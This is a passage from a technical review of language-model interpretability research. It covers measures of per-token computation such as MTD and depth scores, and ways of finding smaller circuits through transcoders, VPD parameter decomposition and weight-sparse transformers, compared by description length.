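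$$\mathrm{MTD}(t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t\,\|\,\tilde{\pi}_t\big) = \sum_v \pi_t(v)\,\ln\frac{\pi_t(v)}{\tilde{\pi}_t(v)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the full model's distribution after reading token $t$, and $\tilde{\pi}_t$ is the head's. If the head can reproduce the prediction, the deeper layers added little at this position. For "The keys to the cabinet", the head receives the full model's finished states for "The keys to the" and the plain embedding of "cabinet". If the full model assigns 80% to "are" and 20% to "is" while the head assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.19 nats. If the head also assigns 80% and 20%, the divergence is zero.

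Multiple Token Divergence (MTD), presented in a 2026 paper of the same name at the machine-learning conference ICLR, therefore measures the computation at one position. A low value doesn't mean that the prediction needs little of the network, because the model may have done all the difficult computation at "keys", and the head would then receive the result without having to compute it.

Herrmann and colleagues tested MTD on the same kind of automata and compared it with hidden-state prediction loss. They trained models for each measure, with and without access to the latest token's embedding. MTD with access separated the complex task from the others most clearly and had the strongest correlation with the machine's complexity, 0.52 after controlling for next-token loss. MTD without access failed because it was also high for memorised machines. Each new token changed the prediction in a way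 the head couldn't anticipate, even when the change was simple.

They also used MiMo-7B, a model that already has such a head, on the MATH problems. The correlation between MTD and difficulty was 0.18 on the solutions supplied with the dataset. On solutions the model wrote itself, it was 0.20 after controlling for next-token loss. Next-token loss on its own fell as the problems got harder, so using it to measure effort would have reversed the order. They found similar results for Mistral 7B, to which they added heads of several sizes.

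MTD's main weakness is that it depends on how good the head is. A very powerful head would match the model on every prediction and give a value near zero, while a very weak one would add little information beyond the next-token loss. A head can also fail on a pattern that is easy for the full model but beyond what one layer can do, in which case MTD measures the head's limits more than the computation the model uses.

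The two measures also give opposite results for correct answers. Correct solutions to mathematics problems tended to have higher hidden-state prediction loss than incorrect ones, but lower MTD. Given one correct and one incorrect solution to the same MATH problem, choosing the one with lower MTD is right 67% of the time. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some models tend to oversimplify their reasoning and others to overcomplicate it. The two experiments used different models, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the measures.

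### Whether harder problems use more layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models carry out the later steps of a problem in later layers, even when each step depends on the one before.

Their main method is to skip a layer and see how much the contributions of later layers change. If $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\bar{h}_l$ is the stream entering it when an earlier layer is missing, the relative change in what layer $l$ adds is

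$$\frac{\big\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l)\big\rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert_2}$$

Researchers computed a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on computation at later tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 had an effect, and their effects were equal, the score would be 20. The score didn't depend on the difficulty of problems from the MATH dataset, or on the number of steps in questions that require chaining several facts together.

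Csordás and colleagues also erased the information at one token from a given layer on. On an arithmetic problem, all the numbers remained important until about the middle of the model, even those it should have needed only for the first step. Skipping layers in the second half affected the current token but had little effect on later ones. They conclude that these layers mostly refine the current prediction and don't build on earlier results.

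This suggests that a deep-thinking token may settle late because the last layers are adjusting probabilities, rather than because the model is doing an extra step of reasoning. But the depth score is an average, so it would miss a change that spread computation to both earlier and later layers. It also wouldn't detect that a harder problem used more heads and neurons in the same layers, which density would count as more computation.

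The table compares the tests that used an independent measure of difficulty. All four correlations control for next-token loss, and the last column gives their squares.

| Measure | Difficulty | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state prediction loss | Complexity of the automaton | 0.37 | 14% |
| MTD | Complexity of the automaton | 0.52 | 27% |
| Hidden-state prediction loss | MATH level | 0.08 | 0.6% |
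| MTD | MATH level | 0.20 | 4% |
| Depth score | MATH level | No relation found | – |

The measures track difficulty best on artificial tasks, where the experimenter knows exactly what the model has to work out. On real problems, difficulty explains very little of the variation in them. One reason may be that a MATH level describes how hard a problem is for people, while most tokens in a solution are routine words and symbols whatever the level. The two MATH correlations also come from different models, so they don't show that MTD is the better measure there.

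Kervadec and colleagues don't compare density with any of these measures. A useful comparison would calculate all of them for the same predictions in one model and control for entropy. If density and MTD still agreed, each would be more credible, because total variation affects density while the quality of a prediction head affects MTD.

### Skipping computation that an input doesn't need

Engineers could make a model run faster by skipping the computation that a given prediction doesn't need. Liu and colleagues' estimate that a model can skip most of its heads and neurons on a given input comes from their 2023 method, *Deja Vu*. Kervadec and colleagues list several successors. Two from 2024 are D-LLM, which selects what to skip for each token, and CATS, which reached 50% sparsity with little loss of accuracy. Fan and colleagues found the same year that simpler tasks need fewer layers.

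If a method keeps a fixed share of the neurons for every token but chooses different ones each time, its success shows that which neurons matter depends on the input, but not that the number needed does. Only a method that varies how much of the model it uses can test that, as Fan and colleagues did with layers. Even then, the test usually measures accuracy on a task rather than the whole output distribution.

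Deleting the same layers for every input gives some further evidence that the amount of computation needed depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its performance on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, but made it worse at mathematics. This seems hard to reconcile with the flat depth score. Perhaps mathematics relies more on the second half of the layers at every level of difficulty, or perhaps small errors harm it more, since one wrong digit spoils an answer.

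More recent work also saves computation on whole responses. The voting method of Chen and colleagues abandons half of its 48 attempts after 50 tokens, but runs the full network for every token it generates. Herrmann and colleagues propose using MTD during generation, so that a model could stop early on an easy task or use extra components when MTD jumps. They leave testing this to future work.

### What density might say about language

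Kervadec and colleagues think density could become a measure of linguistic complexity. Linguists have long debated what makes one sentence more complex than another, and density would be precise and easy to calculate from a language model. Kervadec and colleagues also compare their results with research on people, who are thought to process language efficiently. They suggest that models too use fewer resources for less demanding input, since common words have lower density.

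The comparison with people needs care, because a transformer does as much arithmetic when density is low as when it is high. Low density means that more of the arithmetic was unnecessary. The studies have also tested little of what a linguist would call complexity. They looked at word frequency, position and the model's uncertainty, only in English, and did not examine sentence structure.

Their larger question is whether language models work more like symbolic systems or distributed ones. A symbolic system applies explicit rules to categories, such as "a plural subject takes a plural verb". In a distributed system, many units each contribute a little, and no single unit represents the rule. Boleda, who worked on both density studies, argued in a 2025 paper that language models combine the two approaches. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that density could show how symbolic or distributed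 a model's processing is for each input, with sparser processing being more symbolic.

The data so far give this little support. The January study presented its results as a challenge to symbolic interpretations, but the May study ranked edges differently and found pervasive sparsity, so the overall level of density can't settle the question. The differences between inputs are more stable, but they don't fit the proposal well. The sparsest predictions tend to be common words, and Kervadec and colleagues attribute these predictions to shallow statistics. A model can guess a word because it is common without using a grammatical rule.

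Sparse and symbolic are different properties, since a small set of neurons can store a memorised phrase and a large set can carry out a rule. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b is closer to what a symbolic account predicts, because a few parts carry the subject's number to the verb. To study how density relates to grammar, researchers could compare sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet that the guard locked", add neutral words to make them equally long, and keep only pairs on which the model is equally sure of "are". If the sentence with more structure still had the higher density, that would be evidence that density reflects grammar.

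## Changing the parts or the model so that circuits become smaller

The circuits described so far consist of parts that come with the architecture, such as heads, neurons and the edges between them. These parts need not match the steps of the computation. If each neuron has a role in a hundred unrelated functions, and each function uses many neurons, even a simple behaviour will involve many neurons, and no search will find a small circuit for it. Some researchers have therefore learned new parts from the model's activations, some have split up its weights in a new way, and some have trained a different model whose parts have fewer roles.

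### Why one neuron does many jobs

The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and must represent 1,000 concepts, such as "the subject is plural". If each concept uses ten neurons, each neuron belongs to 100 concepts on average. This overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

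A researcher who counts neurons would find ten carrying the plural signal in "The keys to the cabinet", although the layer is representing only one concept. If the patterns of neurons that represent concepts are random, ablating those ten would also disturb about two-thirds of the other concepts.

*Sparse Transformer* measures the effect in a model where the separate units are known. The model has five layers and was trained on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at any position, which pushes each neuron to specialise. When the researchers trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each neuron in the dense copy combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. Compressing a layer can therefore produce superposition on a large scale, though ordinary models, which never had a sparse layer to imitate, may not have as much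 of it.

### Replacing feed-forward layers with learned features

A *transcoder* is a very wide layer that researchers train to imitate a feed-forward layer while keeping only a few of its own units active. They call these units *features*, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a *cross-layer* transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

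$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the feed-forward layer's output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training penalises active features and the difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output. Letting features write to several layers shortens the circuit, because a concept that matters in five layers can then be one feature instead of five.

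Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic worked mainly on an 18-layer research model. Their largest transcoder for it had 10 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at each token. They tested it only on prompts that the model gets right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases. When the transcoder replaced all of the model's feed-forward layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of these prompts. On the other half, the features alone would explain an answer that the model didn't give.

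To study a particular prompt, they therefore add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between each real layer's output and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run, along with the scaling of the residual stream. The result gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

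$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct paths from $s$ to $t$. A feature's input is the sum of the edges that lead to it. The whole diagram, from input tokens through features and error nodes to the output, is an *attribution graph*.

One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". Other features represent being partway through an acronym that starts with N.

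That summary is much smaller than the graph behind it, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. This leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a researcher then groups similar features by hand to get a diagram like the one for "DAG". The 20% is estimated from the edge weights rather than measured by ablating everything outside the pruned graph, so it can't be compared with the faithfulness scores of earlier circuits.

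### Whether the graph describes the model

An attribution graph describes a replacement for the model, which could reach the same answer as the real model by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and test their graphs by changing a feature's direction in the real model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The results generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

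The error nodes are a more visible problem. They have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops there. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared replications of the method at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, and report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. A graph can therefore be small partly because the transcoder missed much of the computation. The graphs also leave out how the model computed its attention patterns, which a sufficient circuit would need to include. For example, they show what a head carried from "keys" to "cabinet" but not why it attended to "keys".

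In GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that training the transcoder to match the model's output more closely reduced the KL divergence from the model but didn't improve the *replacement score*, their measure of how much of the computation the graph captures.

*Sparse Transformer* provides a direct test, since its layers already consist of sparse units that a transcoder should recover. A transcoder with the same number of units as the real layer, and the same number active, reproduced the layer's output with a normalised squared error of only 0.01. But the average cosine similarity between each real neuron's output vector and the most similar one in the transcoder was 0.71, where 1 means the same direction, so the transcoder produced almost the same output from noticeably different parts. Sparse autoencoders, an older method that reconstructs a layer's output without modelling how the layer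 computes it, did worse, at 0.47.

### Splitting the weights instead

Researchers led by the company Goodfire avoid a replacement model by dividing up the model's own weights. Their method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

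Each term $U_c V_c^{\top}$ is a *rank-one subcomponent*. It measures how much of one direction, $V_c$, its input contains, and outputs that amount of another direction, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate functions that share neurons. Subcomponents in the attention layers often span several heads, which a count of heads would miss.

A second neural network estimates each subcomponent's *causal importance*, $g_c$, at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it should be possible to remove it. The test then sets each subcomponent to a strength of

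$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

where 1 is full strength and 0 is removed. An important subcomponent always stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength, depending on $r_c$. Training requires the output to stay close to the original model's for every choice of the $r_c$, and it rewards low importance values, so that few subcomponents count as needed.

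An ordinary sufficiency test checks only the case where every unimportant part is removed. VPD requires every set of parts that contains the important ones to suffice. Two subcomponents whose effects cancel could therefore pass as unimportant in the ordinary test, but both count as important under VPD because removing only one would change the output.

VPD's stricter test also prevents cheating. Someone could pass the ordinary test by inventing a separate small matrix for every text in the training data, chosen to give the right output on that text alone. Each prediction would then need exactly one matrix, but the matrices would have nothing to do with how the model works. They would fail VPD's test because turning on another text's matrix would usually ruin the prediction. For the same reason, explanations that pass can be combined. If one set of subcomponents explains "The keys to the cabinet"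 and another explains a different sentence, the two sets together should work on both.

There are too many combinations of thousands of strengths to try them all, so during training VPD tries some at random and finds others with an *adversary*, a procedure that adjusts the $r_c$ step by step to make the output as wrong as possible.

A perfect adversary would be too strict a test. Suppose 1,000 inactive functions each add 0.01 of noise to a logit, half of them upwards and half downwards. The noise cancels, but an adversary could remove the 500 that push downwards and raise the logit by 5. The researchers therefore evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that must make the same choices for all the texts in a batch, so that the test targets systematic faults instead.

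### How many subcomponents a prediction needs

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero at each token, and 92 of the 205 were in the last layer.

How much accuracy drops depends on what happens to the others. The table shows the average loss on new text and the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. All rows except the original leave out the remainder $\Delta$.

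| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the 205 important subcomponents, the loss rises by 0.23, which means that the probability of the actual next token falls by about a fifth on (geometric) average. This is a small drop in accuracy by the standards of interpretability methods, but it undoes most of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training. The 205 subcomponents are therefore enough to approximate the model's predictions.

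The decomposition is less robust to the adversary. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents destroy the output. The researchers don't know how much robustness an explanation needs, but they expect that a better method could achieve more.

They also looked for the subcomponents that predict a single token. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The search only had to keep "her" likely with everything else removed, and it found six subcomponents. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote pronouns. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

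However, an adversary that could choose the strengths of the other subcomponents brought the probability below 0.0005. When the search required the circuit to withstand an adversary, the circuit grew to 150 subcomponents. Under attack, this larger circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.443, so even 150 subcomponents did not quite determine the model's answer.

The same prediction in the same model thus needs six parts or 150, depending on the test. Six parts can produce "her", but the researchers argue that they explain poorly what the model does, because they don't suppress the other computations that would lead to different words. The researchers suspect that most published circuits have this fault, because few were tested against an adversary. But no real sentence would turn subcomponents on and off in the combinations that the adversary picks, so someone who only wants to know how the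 model behaves on real text may reasonably accept a circuit between the two sizes.

VPD avoids one objection to transcoders, because any selection of its subcomponents is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. But its explanations aren't clearly sparser than those of transcoders. When each method was trained with its usual objective, VPD reproduced the model better for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives matched.

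The method also takes a lot of computation. The network that estimates causal importance has about 540 million parameters, calculated from its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it analyses.

### Training a model to have fewer connections

Researchers can also train a model so that its circuits are simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI in which almost all weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

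A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few *channels*, the individual entries of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training favours neurons with fewer functions.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over the training data. At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

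The factor of 16 compares numbers of edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight between two parts of the circuit. Part of the difference therefore comes directly from setting weights to zero. A dense circuit in which 20 neurons each read from 20 channels has 400 edges. A sparse circuit with the same neurons and channels might have 25, which would make it 16 times smaller without using fewer neurons. The sparse circuit would still be easier to explain, because it would have fewer connections to account for.

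The circuits were also necessary: ablating one severely hurt the model's performance on its task.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head finds the position that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value from there, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's four central components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person could check what else they do.

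Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the list grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.05 among 40. The full model did fail this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a mechanism than a high faithfulness score on the inputs used to find it.

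Even these circuits, which Gao and colleagues chose because they looked simple, each took a researcher about a day of work. The researchers had to remove some leftover nodes by hand, and in more complex tasks many nodes still served several purposes.

### What sparsity costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Hardware multiplies full matrices much faster than it skips scattered zeros. Making a model of a fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the leading ones.

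A sparse model might still help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with *bridges* that translate between their activations before every attention and feed-forward layer. They trained the pair so that a run could switch from one model to the other partway through and still give nearly the same output as the dense model. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second task.

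These experiments show that some of the sparse model's concepts correspond to directions in the dense model, but not that the dense model has an equally small circuit for using them.

### Later work on sparse models

*Sparse Transformer* limits how many neurons can fire instead of how many weights are nonzero. Over 15 prompts, the median was 12 neurons per prediction, and 14 of the prompts reached the required faithfulness within 50 neurons. In an earlier example, the model continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", and eleven neurons keep 95% of that word's probability. Some of these neurons respond to "for", "something" and "to", one responds to hunger, and others promote verbs or "eat".

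The search considered only feed-forward neurons. All the attention heads kept running, so 12 neurons are not the whole computation.

With this kind of sparsity, the model needed 32 neurons per layer for each entry in its residual stream, while a dense model with the same loss needed only four. In an automated test of whether a language model could describe what a neuron responds to, the sparse model's neurons scored 0.87 and the dense model's scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

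In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people could understand a weight-sparse transformer one weight at a time, without first choosing a task. They set a single feed-forward weight to zero, found where in a text the prediction changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered around words like "called" and "shouted".

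They tested a rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the lost accuracy. Restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half the text and keep working on ten new samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
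| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture and training text, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparsity helps. But even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. A rule also only describes when a weight matters, so a person would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

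### Counting bits instead of parts

The smallest possible circuit has one part, the whole model. This is useless as an explanation, but nothing in a count of parts rules it out. The count also can't compare a neuron with a feature that writes to 17 layers. A fairer measure is *description length*, the number of bits it takes to write the explanation down. It has two costs: describing the available parts, and naming the ones that each prediction uses. For a set of inputs, the total is

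$$L = L(\text{parts}) + \sum_{x} \log_2 \binom{n}{k_x}$$

where $n$ is the number of available parts and $k_x$ is the number used on input $x$. The binomial coefficient counts the possible selections, and its logarithm is the number of bits needed to single one out, once the number of parts is known.

In Oskin's model with 46,080 components, naming the eight that can produce a token takes about 109 bits, and naming the 53 that account for 90% of the token's net logit takes about 590. These bits only identify the components. A neuron in this model has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so describing eight neurons takes 12,288 numbers, or about 197,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

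The table shows the results of the same calculation for other circuits, based on their published sizes. The calculation assumes that each part has one vector for reading and one for writing, so it leaves out the weights that determine where a head attends. For "her", the choices include which of the three tokens a subcomponent acts on.

| Circuit | Parts chosen | Bits to name them | Numbers inside them |
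|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin, sufficient set | 8 of 46,080 | 109 | 12,288 |
| Oskin, 90% of the net logit | 53 of 46,080 | 590 | 81,408 |
| *Sparse Transformer*, median prompt | 12 of 40,960 | 155 | 6,144 |
| VPD, "her" without an adversary | 6 of 29,916 | 80 | 18,432 |
| VPD, "her" with an adversary | 150 of 29,916 | 1,357 | up to 576,000 |
| VPD, everything at one token | 205 of 9,972 | 1,436 | 315,000–787,000 |

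The six subcomponents contain more numbers than the eight neurons, because a feed-forward subcomponent reads from or writes to all 3,072 neurons of its layer. The 12 neurons from *Sparse Transformer* contain the fewest numbers in the table, partly because that model's residual stream is a third as wide as the others'. The string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues would need far fewer numbers, one for each of its nine connections plus a few constants, although one also has to specify where in the network the connections are.

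Identifying each part takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. Suppose a pruned attribution graph contains 300 features in total, chosen from 10 million at each of 10 tokens. Identifying them takes about 5,900 bits, or about 20 per feature, compared with about 14 for each of Oskin's eight components. An early feature in that transcoder also needs one vector for reading and up to 17 for writing, which is up to nine times as many vectors as a neuron needs.

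The dictionary only has to be described once, so a large one can shorten the total description if its parts recur across many predictions. The cheat with a separate matrix for every text fails by this measure because no matrix is reused across texts. With a million texts, naming the right matrix takes only 20 bits, but the dictionary would contain a million matrices.

In VPD, a related argument determines when to split a subcomponent. An error in a subcomponent's numbers does damage every time the model uses that subcomponent, so frequently used subcomponents need more precise numbers. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used 16 times as often needs two more bits per number to keep the total damage the same. Training therefore includes a penalty that rises slightly faster than frequency of use, which favours two specialised subcomponents over one that does two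 unrelated jobs.

A short list of weights can still perform a computation that is hard to follow, so description length is an imperfect measure too. The VPD researchers say they minimise the description of the parameters because they have no good measure of how simple the computation itself is. Bits also don't measure how much a person already knows. For example, "fires after an opening quotation mark" is a short explanation only for someone who knows what a quotation mark is.

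The measure also ranks descriptions differently for one prediction than for a whole ability. Lindsey and colleagues discuss the example of addition. Other researchers have found evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show features that act like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of numbers. For 57 + 39 alone, naming a few table entries may well be the shorter description. For every sum the model can do, the helix is shorter because one rule replaces many table entries.
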